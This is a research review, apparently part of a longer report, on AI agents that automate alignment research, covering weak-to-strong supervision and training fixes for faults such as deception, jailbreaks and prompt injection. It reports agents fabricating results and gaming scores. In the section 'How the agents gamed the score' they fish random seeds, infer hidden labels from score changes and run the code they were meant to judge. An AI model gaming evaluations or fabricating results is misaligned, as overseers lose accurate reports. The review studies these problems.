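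### MAP-Elites as a research strategy

*Heuresis* (Antoniades, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of quality-diversity search in this setting. It compares greedy search with five other strategies in language-model pretraining, reinforcement learning and unlearning. Two of the five, MAP-Elites and Go-Explore, use archives. Go-Explore returns to stored earlier results and explores from there. A third strategy runs parallel islands. Curiosity and Omni are divergent strategies, which push the search towards ideas unlike those it has already tried.

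The researchers scored 3,222 runs, an average of 179 for each combination of strategy and area, which is close to the budget of an AAR team. They rated the results for quality, diversity and novelty compared with published work.

No idea received the highest novelty rating, "Original", and only a few had as little as "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. None of these scored close to the best known recipes, and only one reached the top ten for quality. The researchers conclude that the strategies can steer where ideas land but "do not expand the quality-novelty frontier".

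The frontier consists of the ideas that no other idea beats on both quality and novelty. Suppose greedy search finds one idea with a quality of 90 and a novelty of 10, and another with a quality of 60 and a novelty of 40. A strategy that finds many more ideas like the second has steered the search toward novelty without extending the frontier. To extend it, the strategy would have to find, for example, an idea with a quality of 80 and a novelty of 50, or one with a quality of 95 and any level of novelty.

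That last case matters most to a team that wants one good fix, since it has no reason to care whether the fix is original. Read literally, the conclusion means that the best method from the archives was no better than the best from the other strategies. This is discouraging for quality-diversity search at a realistic budget, although another descriptor might have done better. The result is more encouraging for a team that wants a repertoire, since a harness that can steer ideas towards different regions could supply one.

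The novelty ratings are more directly relevant to novelty filters. If unfamiliar ideas rarely score near the top, a filter that rejects familiar ones will often exclude the best methods. However, Antoniades and colleagues judged novelty against earlier research, and ideas can differ from each other without being new. For example, an archive of three well-known training methods that work on different principles would be varied, even though it would add nothing to the literature.

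The agents also cheated. The researchers confirmed 40 fabrications in 1,628 of the scored runs, a rate of about 2.5 per cent. At the same rate, an AAR team would have about four false results among its 150 attempts. In a greedy search, a single fabricated score at the top can misdirect every later attempt, but people are likely to examine the top result closely. An archive limits the damage to one cell at a time, but it also has more places where a false result can go unnoticed. A moderately high fabricated score would not stand out on a leaderboard, but in an archive it could hold a cell with few competitors for the rest of the run and keep being used as a parent for new attempts. Anyone who runs an archive would therefore need to check the result in every cell, including the mediocre ones.

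### Three novel solutions in 252

New ideas seem to be rare outside the strategies in *Heuresis* too. Li and colleagues gave seven language models three attempts at each of 36 tasks, mostly in engineering and optimization. They kept each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort these into eight categories using the code changes and the agent's journal. They then checked by hand every solution that Claude had labelled novel.

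Only three of the best attempts, or 1.2 per cent, kept their label as new ideas. The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined known techniques. Another 16 solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, and half of those came from GPT-5.5.

The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat 2.0, none of which had the highest overall score. Kimi's solution predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving, shifting the last frame accordingly and then correcting the remaining errors. The steps were familiar, but applying them to this task was new. The other two solutions also used known components in an unexpected way.

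This count probably understates how often the agents had new ideas. Li and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of every three attempts, which left out any novel solution that scored lower. They also checked by hand only the solutions that Claude had called novel, which removes false positives but can't recover novel solutions that Claude missed. An archive is supposed to preserve unusual methods with poor first scores, and a sample of top-scoring attempts can't show how many such methods the agents produced and dropped.

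The study does offer some evidence that a harness can prompt an agent to change direction. The researchers had another model study runs on three tasks and use them to improve the harness. Among other things, the model added a reminder, after every five saved changes, to consider whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent responded by replacing its Python program with one in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The improved harness raised average scores by 0.06 on similar tasks it had not been tuned on, but brought no clear gain on other types of task.

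### Ideas judged on paper

Training a model to test every idea takes a lot of compute, so one option is to search over written proposals and test only the best. *IDEAgent* (2026) applies quality-diversity search in this way. Its agents develop ideas in separate lineages, fix weaknesses that reviewers point out, and compare each new idea with finished ideas and their ancestors, as well as with rejected proposals.

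The researchers measure success by Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that are all good enough and all different from one another. In symbols,

$$\text{Yield} = \max\{|S| : q(i) \geq \tau \text{ and } d(i,j) \geq \delta \text{ for all } i \neq j \text{ in } S\}$$

where $q$ is the quality of an idea, $d$ is the difference between two ideas, and $\tau$ and $\delta$ are the minimum values that count. Suppose that four ideas, A to D, are good enough. B is too similar to both A and C, but all the other pairs differ sufficiently. The largest acceptable set is A, C and D, so the Yield is 3. Unlike the QD-score, this measure gives no credit for a crowd of mediocre ideas, because an idea below the quality threshold counts for nothing.

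On 32 computer science topics, IDEAgent reached 3.89 times the Yield of the best competing system and found at least one acceptable idea on eight times as many topics. The competing system therefore succeeded on at most four topics and had zero Yield on the rest, which makes a large ratio easier to achieve. IDEAgent's advantage might have been smaller with a lower quality threshold.

These figures measure how good the ideas look on paper. A judge can tell whether a proposal is clear, logical and different from the others, but only an experiment can show whether the method works. *Heuresis* gives reason to doubt that unfamiliar ideas will score well when tested. Methods that differ on paper can also produce models that behave alike, and an agent may be unable to carry out a good proposal. For example, T5 was a reasonable choice for the text tasks on MLE-bench, but the agents that kept returning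 to it often had nothing to submit.

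## Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision: assigned directions against free choice

Wen and colleagues tested diverse seeding on an alignment problem with two teams of nine AARs. They assigned each member of one team a different research direction and let the members of the other choose their own. The team with assigned directions progressed faster and finished far ahead. This is the main evidence for variety from the AAR studies, but each condition had only one team, and neither team used an archive.

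### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train language models largely on people's judgements of which answers are good. That will stop working if models produce work too complicated for people to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this problem in advance in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by replacing the human judge with a small language model, the teacher. The teacher labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The student might learn to copy the teacher's mistakes, but a large model has usually learned a good deal about the task already, and imperfect labels may be enough to get it to use that knowledge.

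The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{ws} - a_w}{a_s - a_w}$$

Here $a_w$ is the teacher's accuracy, $a_{ws}$ is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and $a_s$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 per cent and the student's is 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 per cent with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

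When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chat reply people prefer, the kind of task Wen and colleagues gave their agents.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with people supervising a more capable machine is imperfect. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so they may imitate a human teacher's errors more easily than today's students imitate a small model's. Today's students were also trained on a lot of text by people who can do the task well, which may make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. A method with a high PGR might therefore work less well when people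 use it to supervise a more capable model.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

The teacher in the AAR study was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small models that anyone can download. Each training run for the student took less than two hours. Some of the test questions came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from two other benchmarks.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third took labels from the student's own judgement, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents with assigned directions then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. With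 the accuracies in the example above, the student's accuracy would rise from 64.6 to 79.4 per cent.

This is a very large improvement for the money, but the agents had advantages over the researchers. They could invent new methods and start from the researchers' code, while the researchers were tuning existing methods. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

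### Assigned directions and free choice

The assigned directions were deliberately loose. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 454*, quotes one, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". PaperAgent's *How 9 Parallel Claude Agents Surpassed Human Researchers in Weak‑to‑Strong Supervision* reports that the agents in the other team all received the same prompt, with no direction. Both teams could share findings and code.

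| | Assigned directions | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A different vague direction for each agent | The same prompt for all |
| Speed of improvement | Much faster | Slower |
| Best PGR | 0.97 | Somewhat under 0.69 |
| Idea entropy | No collapse | Fell quickly |

The free team's figure is approximate because Anthropic reports it only as almost triple the human baseline of 0.23. Even without assigned directions, the agents did far better than the human-tuned methods.

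Claude sorted the ideas into eleven method families, including data filtering, curriculum (the order in which the student sees examples) and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The free team soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. Wen and colleagues call this narrowing entropy collapse. For example, if six of nine agents work on self-training and the other three each work in a family of their own, the entropy is 1.45 bits, less than half of the maximum. The comparison excludes the late part of the run, when fewer than five agents were still working.

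The assignments themselves produced some of the difference between the teams. An agent told to try interpretability tools will naturally propose something that Claude classifies as model internals. The assigned team also stayed varied later, which is more informative because by then its members could read about one another's successes and were free to abandon their directions.

The free agents probably converged partly because they were nine copies of one model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that agents with the same weights and training may produce more correlated research than people do. The paper is mainly concerned with evidence, since agreement among nine copies with the same blind spot counts for much less than agreement among nine independent researchers. The same correlation would also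 lead nine copies to explore fewer directions.

Diverse seeding alone, with a short phrase for each agent, kept the assigned team from converging. The result is therefore evidence for starting agents in different places, but it doesn't show whether selecting parents from an archive would help. If anything, it makes an archive look less necessary.

### How far to trust the comparison

Each condition had only one team, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was luck. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling the agents within each team, so the intervals reflect variation among teammates but not how much a second team would differ from the first. Agents that share a forum also influence one another, so one early success can change what the whole team does.

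Repeated runs of research agents can differ a lot, as the eight runs by Cai and colleagues showed. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition in their own AAR study, the results varied by more than the differences between harness versions that they were trying to measure. The gap here is large, at least 0.28, so it may well be real. But Chen and colleagues later tested seven teams per condition on a different problem and found no benefit from seeding agents with different human ideas.

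A second difficulty is that people who knew the field had chosen the assigned directions, so each direction was a hint that a line of work was worth trying. The free team had no such hints, and the assigned team may have done better because of them rather than because its agents worked on different things. Giving every agent in a free team the full list of directions would help separate the two explanations. If that team still converged on self-training and still finished behind, the assignment itself would be the likely cause.

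This bears on critics' wider claim that AI models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or only diversity. Anthropic similarly suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of taste. But people chose the directions for the team that reached 0.97, so it had some human taste to draw on. Clark thinks the real question is when machines will be able to propose good directions themselves.

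Experience from developing the system suggests they could not yet do so reliably. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, and the results were much worse than with vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches such as self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many ideas also sounded principled but did not work, and committing to them early wasted compute. Anyone who fills an archive from a prepared list of ideas could run into both problems.

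### Two methods the agents found

The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Earlier research gave some grounds for pessimism. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had generally negative results with modified loss functions and with several methods based on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Yet the best of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail depends on a probe, and it reached a PGR of 0.93.

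That method first works out which of the teacher's labels to trust. The student reads each pair of replies in both orders, and the probe finds a pattern in the student's activations that favours the same reply in either order. Finding the pattern takes no labels, but it doesn't establish which end of the pattern means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples. The student then trains on a sample weighted towards examples where the probe and teacher agree.

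Next, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves them in whatever direction makes its answers more consistent and more confident. In simplified form, the measure for one pair of replies is

$$F = \bigl(1 - |p_1 - (1 - p_2)|\bigr) \times |2p_1 - 1|$$

where $p_1$ is the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and $p_2$ is the same probability after the two replies have swapped places. If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.2, the student clearly prefers the same reply both times, and $F$ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever reply comes first might give 0.9 both times, and then $F$ is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The final predictions combine 16 students trained in this way, leaving out the most extreme values.

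$F$ does not measure whether answers are correct. A student that always preferred the longer reply, with complete confidence, would get a perfect score of 1. The method presumably works because the first stage already makes the student right most of the time, so making it more consistent removes more errors than it adds.

The other method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels by estimating how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It starts by asking the untrained student for its opinion of each pair, using several prompts and both orders. It then combines this opinion with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that reply A is better, but the teacher chose B. On examples of this kind, the method estimates that the teacher chooses B 30 per cent of the time when A is better and 60 per cent of the time when B is better.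 The corrected probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.54$$

so the student trains on a label that leans slightly towards A. If the teacher were wrong only 10 per cent of the time on such examples, the probability would drop to 0.21 and the label would follow the teacher. After training, the student's opinions are better than before, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and correct the labels again. It does this twice.

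These methods are elaborate, but a reader can follow why they might work. The researchers call another method, Overlap Density, "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the student internally groups similar examples, with some preference for examples on which the teacher was moderately unsure. This method reached 0.75.

All five methods scored at least 0.62, far above the human-tuned best, and they work on noticeably different principles. The agents therefore produced a small repertoire without anyone maintaining an archive. The researchers could choose from it when testing whether the gains carried over to other tasks.

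### Mathematics, code and a production model

They took two methods found on the chat task and used them to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics, but Anthropic reports that it made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

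This gives some support to keeping a repertoire, since a team with only the second method would have had nothing useful for code. But the method that scored highest on chat also did better on both new tasks, so a team that kept only that method would have lost nothing.

The production test was less successful. The researchers adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which chat replies people find helpful. Their best configuration improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, it was the one that corrects labels by Bayes' rule, which scored 0.78 on the original task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have had a production test.

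The researchers think the model's initial opinions were too weak to correct the labels, similar to the second method's problem on code. They had obtained those opinions in the simplest way, by making the model choose A or B in a single word, and letting it reason first might have worked better. One method in one configuration is too little evidence to conclude that AAR methods fail at scale. But the result does show that a method can depend on something the small models happened to have, and a search that scores ideas on one pair of models cannot detect this.

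### How the agents gamed the score

The agents earned some of their high scores through shortcuts rather than by learning from a weak teacher. They found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also exploited the scoring server, either by repeating a training run with different random seeds and building on the luckiest result, or by working out hidden labels from changes in the score. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each patch. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

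The agents could submit as often as they liked. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. Testing on questions from a different source did not expose the shortcuts, because the methods that exploited them in mathematics and code also did well on the harder test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

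Unlimited submissions inflate the best score even when no agent cheats. If an agent submits 100 equally good methods with a true PGR of 0.90, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.03, the best of the 100 will score about 0.975 on average. The 0.97 may be somewhat too high for this reason, although the score of 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that most of the gain is real.

Gaming could also account for part of the assigned team's lead, because agents that try many approaches will try more ways of exploiting the score. This effect is probably small, since the researchers chose the chat task for the comparison because it was the hardest of the three to game.

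### The case against evolutionary search

Wen and colleagues object that evolutionary search uses only an idea's score and ignores the logs that would explain a failure. They grant that it can keep ideas varied by giving extra attempts to neglected directions with low scores. But a method might get a negative PGR only because its gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights, grew out of control, and an agent could fix that by changing the settings. They also expect agents, unlike a fixed selection rule, to get better at this as language models improve.

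The evidence for this is thin. It comes from development runs, and although the researchers say these showed consistent patterns, they did not validate them at full scale. They also report no scores for an evolutionary version of their system.

Another problem with the argument is that deciding what to do about a failed run is separate from deciding which earlier method to build on next. An archive determines only the second, and it could store each method's training logs for the agent, just as the AARs' system already stored findings and code. In the development runs, agents made better use of shared findings when the harness copied everything into their sandboxes to browse than when they had to query a remote database, which suggests sharing the logs the same way.

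Whether the search can return to a failed run depends on the archive's rules. Suppose the method with runaway gradients scores −0.2. If it is the first of its kind, MAP-Elites puts it in an empty cell, where it is as likely as any other stored method to become the next parent. An agent may then diagnose and repair it, whereas a greedy search would never go back to it. But if the cell already holds a method that scores 0.3, MAP-Elites discards the failed one even if the fault was easy to fix, so the objection is sound in that case. One remedy is to let the agent read the logs and correct obvious faults before the score counts, though this requires another training run.

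In the study's main experiment, the free team chose what to try next with access to every shared finding, and it converged on a few families, much like the Picbreeder agents that chose their own parents. This suggests that agents may be poor at dividing a team's effort among ideas even if they are good at working out why a run failed. It could make sense to leave diagnosis to the agents and have the harness divide the effort. Wen and colleagues divided it with a list of directions, and did not test whether an archive would do it better.

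## Ten alignment failures: variety of ideas and the quality of the fix

Four months after the nine-agent study, Chen and colleagues tested diverse seeding again, with seven teams per condition instead of one, and found no benefit. The test was part of a larger study in which teams of five AARs worked on ten faults in small open models. The agents reduced every fault, some greatly, and most teams settled on one kind of method.

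### Headroom closed

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In runs of up to 48 hours per fault, they proposed 1,601 methods in all.

The score starts from the headroom that a method closes on each benchmark:

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the untrained model's result, $s$ is the trained model's result, and 1 is a perfect result. If a model resists flattery in 40 per cent of conversations before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent, of the headroom. The total over $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean

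$$G = \left(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

or zero if any $c_i$ is zero or negative.

A side experiment in the study shows why the rule is so strict. It concerned prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text the model has to process. A team that saw its score on only one benchmark found a method that closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom there, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two other benchmarks for the same fault. The first row below uses these results, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

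| Headroom closed on three benchmarks (%) | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70.9, −11.9, 2.0 | 20.3 | 0 |
| 70.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

With an ordinary average, the narrow method would have scored nearly as high as one that helped everywhere. The drawback of the rule used instead is that a method with two excellent results and one failure scores the same as a method that does nothing, although it may be a much better parent. The agents could still spot such a method because the evaluator also reported its result on each benchmark.

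The result was similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark and raised its score on that benchmark. But the winning methods changed scores on the benchmarks their teams had not worked on by an average of less than 0.03 in either direction. Variety in the benchmarks therefore clearly mattered, regardless of how much variety in the ideas did.

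### What the best methods achieved

| Fault | Methods proposed | Headroom closed by the best (%) | Methods using the most common type of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| Deception | 162 | 82 | 90 |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79 | 94 |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67 | 59 |
| Social bias | 169 | 60 | 61 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57 | 96 |
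| Power seeking | 125 | 41 | 95 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40 | 88 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39 | 51 |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26 | 98 |

For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied a leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length of conversation.

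Passing one unseen benchmark is limited evidence that a fix generalises. The narrow method for prompt injection closed 69.4 per cent of the headroom on the unseen benchmark for that fault but failed on two others, so a team that used only the first benchmark would have accepted it.

The audits also suggest that the last gains in leaderboard score may add little safety. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places on the deception leaderboard. The untrained model's rating was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the bottom of the leaderboard raised it to 8.1, one from near the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model's rating was 8.7, the middle method's was 2.5 and the winner's was 2.1. Eight methods are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers present this as an open question. If the pattern holds,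 a search could give up a few points of score for variety without losing much safety.

The winning methods for all ten faults also lowered scores for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. Every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, but the samples were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 points. Chen and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, without the word "reliably", and they write in its abstract that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

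A monitor found agents attempting to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 was a method that the researchers reported as best.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The participants submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AAR teams took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

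The people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas each AAR result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the AARs' advantage also depends heavily on which figures are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AARs' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20 per cent. It also reports that the best AAR method did only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

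For deception, at least, people and agents arrived at the same kind of method. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using its own honest answers as the training data. The AAR's version added matched pairs of examples. In one example of each pair, the prompt states something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model has to correct it. In the other, the statement is true and the model has to continue from it. The pairs teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it reads.

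### Larger models and a Claude checkpoint

In the main runs, a fix for one fault could make another worse without affecting the score. In two further runs, twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and a Petri audit rated ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. The plain geometric mean would have been zero whenever one of the ten failed to improve, so the researchers changed it to

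$$G' = \frac{m}{10}\left(\prod_{i \in I} c_i\right)^{1/m}$$

where $I$ is the set of behaviours that improved and $m$ is how many there are. Improving all ten by 20 per cent gives a score of 20 per cent, and so does improving five of them by 40 per cent.

The best accepted methods scored 21.6 per cent on the smaller model and 38.7 per cent on the larger one. Another method for the smaller model scored 48.0 per cent and beat the accepted one on nine of the ten behaviours, but the researchers rejected it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. They were right to reject it as a finished product, but it might have been a useful stepping stone for an agent that could fix the refusals.

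The most practical test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison probably makes the agent's method look better than it is, because the agent was optimizing the audit score directly. The comparison also covers only the ten faults in the study.

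### One kind of method per fault

In seven of the ten runs, at least 88 per cent of the methods used the same basic type of training. For sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization. On the six-cell grid from the start of this report, nearly all the sycophancy methods would fall under distillation.

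Chen and colleagues think the agents followed whatever method dominated the literature on each fault. The agents were also copies of one model, as in the nine-agent study, and this may have narrowed their ideas further.

Whether the convergence did any harm is a separate matter. For sycophancy, the researchers reran the search with restrictions on what the agents could try:

| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed (%) |
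|---|---|
| Plain imitation of public data | 6.0 |
| Plain imitation of any permitted data | 4.5 |
| Imitation plus distillation from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7 |
| Any type of training | 26.4 |

Each row is a single run, so the difference between the first two rows means little. But the team was right to abandon plain imitation on this fault, because it never got beyond 6 per cent in two runs of at least 150 methods each. A MAP-Elites archive with the type of training as its descriptor would have kept drawing parents from the plain-imitation family until the run ended.

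The useful variety was within the popular family. About three quarters of the methods in the unrestricted run also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a behaviour. The winning method used steering to make a less sycophantic version of the model, then trained the original to match that version's output. An archive sorted by type of training would have put this method in the same cell as ordinary distillation, where the two would have competed, but a finer descriptor could have kept both.

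For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, agents began mostly with imitation and switched to preference optimization once it scored better. This is some evidence against the worry that a leaderboard keeps agents on the first family of methods that works. But they switched about halfway through the runs, and might have done so sooner with a broader search.

### Did broader searches do better?

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with their performance. They measured breadth as idea entropy divided by the maximum for each fault. On average, this ratio stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly while the best score kept rising.

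Most teams narrowed to a single mechanism partway through, but the teams working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking explored several to the end. Those three closed 57, 40 and 96 per cent of the headroom, and the other seven closed between 26 and 82 per cent. Neither approach shows a visible advantage, but the ten faults differ so much in difficulty that one run of each would be unlikely to reveal one. It would be better to compare broad and narrow teams working on the same fault.

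The measured variety also depends on how the methods are categorized. All 44 of the team's methods for reward hacking used the same basic type of training, so grouping them by training type shows no variety. The entropy was calculated over narrower method families, which an agent drew up from the literature on each failure, and by that measure the team explored widely until it stopped.

On average, the teams reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues infer that the exploratory phase is the productive one. They may be right, but the timing alone is poor evidence, because early attempts bring the largest gains in almost any search and the entropy had not fallen much by the end.

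Without the forum, the five agents could not see or copy one another's results, which should have made convergence harder. The best sycophancy method then closed 17.1 per cent after 150 attempts, compared with 23.3 per cent with the forum. If isolation did make the agents' ideas more varied, the variety did not make up for the loss of shared findings. But the researchers ran each version only once and did not report the entropy without the forum. A third version, with no internet access but with the literature survey, reached 29.4 per cent. There is no obvious reason why losing the internet should help, so a difference of six points in either direction may well be luck.

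### No seed, one seed or five

The seeding experiment avoids many of these problems because it repeats each condition on the same fault. All the teams tried to make Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, resist jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea. In another seven, all five agents on a team received the same idea, and each team received a different one. In the last seven, each agent on a team received a different idea, drawn at random from the seven that people had proposed for this fault.

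Each idea was a complete method, written up as a short paper. The agent had instructions to implement the method faithfully, then improve it and combine it with other techniques. The agent could abandon it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better.

The researchers tracked each team's idea entropy over eight method families. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equally common families, which makes the figures easier to interpret:

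| Team | Entropy near the start | Equivalent number of families | Entropy in the second half | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human idea | not reported | not reported | about 0.4 | 1.3 |
| One shared idea | 1.5 | 2.8 | about 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Five different ideas | 1.9 | 3.7 | about 0.4 | 1.3 |

So five seeds gave a team roughly one more family at the start. That lead disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the run, about ten of every eleven proposals came from one family, whatever the team had started with.

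The scores did not differ reliably either. The average for each condition stayed within the others' confidence intervals throughout, and the teams with no human idea ended with the highest average. Chen and colleagues had also compared 30 runs that started from a shared human idea with 30 that did not, across seven faults, and found that the two groups performed similarly.

This is much better evidence than one team per condition, though seven runs could still miss a moderate difference. The result may not apply to better seeds. The best of the seven human ideas for jailbreaks closed only about 10 per cent of the headroom on its own, while the best AAR method in the main run closed 67 per cent. Agents had good reason to drop such weak ideas, and might have kept five better ones for longer. The ideas may also have been similar, since a shared seed already gave 1.5 bits and five different ones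 added only 0.4.

The experiment's main limitation is that it changed how varied the teams were for only about the first eighth of a run. This brief difference had little effect, but the experiment did not test whether a lasting one would matter.

### Requiring surprise

Chen and colleagues applied the novelty filter to sycophancy and power seeking. Throughout the run, it pushed agents away from ideas already in the literature, but not away from one another's ideas.

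| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the winning method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Headroom closed (%) | 23 | 34 | 41 | 41 |
| Petri audit | safer than with the filter | barely safer than no training | safer than no training | far safer than without the filter |

The higher surprise ratings were almost guaranteed, since the filter rejected anything rated 60 or below. Still, the agents were able to find methods that passed, and at least one method per fault matched or beat the ordinary search. *Heuresis* had given reason to expect worse, because unfamiliar ideas rarely scored near the top there.

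The gain on sycophancy is less impressive than it looks. The filtered run closed 34 per cent, but the run without internet access had reached 29.4 per cent with no filter. The filtered method also raised the benchmark score by half, yet in the audit's open conversations it left the model only slightly less sycophantic than before any training, which is a plain case of proxy error.

The result for power seeking was the opposite. The two winning methods had the same benchmark score, but the surprising one was far safer at every length of conversation, so nobody could have chosen between them by score alone. This is a good reason to keep several methods that work differently and audit them all. It only weakly supports the filter itself, which helped on one fault and hurt on the other.

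### Why the two studies disagree

In the nine-agent study, the team with assigned directions finished far ahead of the team without them. The two experiments differ in more than their results:

| | Nine-agent study | Seeding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weak teacher | Resisting jailbreaks |
| What each agent started with | A vague direction | A complete method |
| Shared background | Code for published baselines | A survey of the literature |
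| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| Did the varied teams stay varied? | Yes | No |
| Did they score higher? | Yes, by a wide margin | No |

Chance could account for the whole disagreement, because the first study had only one team on each side and nobody has repeated it.

The literature survey is a more specific explanation. Every team in the later study, including those with no human idea, began with a survey that listed plausible directions and explained how to reproduce each method. The free team in the earlier study had no such list, and may have needed one. In the sycophancy runs without internet access, the headroom closed rose from 20.7 to 29.4 per cent with the survey, which is consistent with this explanation, though each figure comes from one run. Giving the survey to several free teams on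 the weak-to-strong problem would test the explanation directly.

A stronger model might also need less guidance. Opus 4.8 may be better than Opus 4.6 at choosing which family to pursue, in which case converging early would harm its results less, though it was evidently no better at keeping its ideas varied. This explanation is a guess, because neither study ran both models on the same problem.

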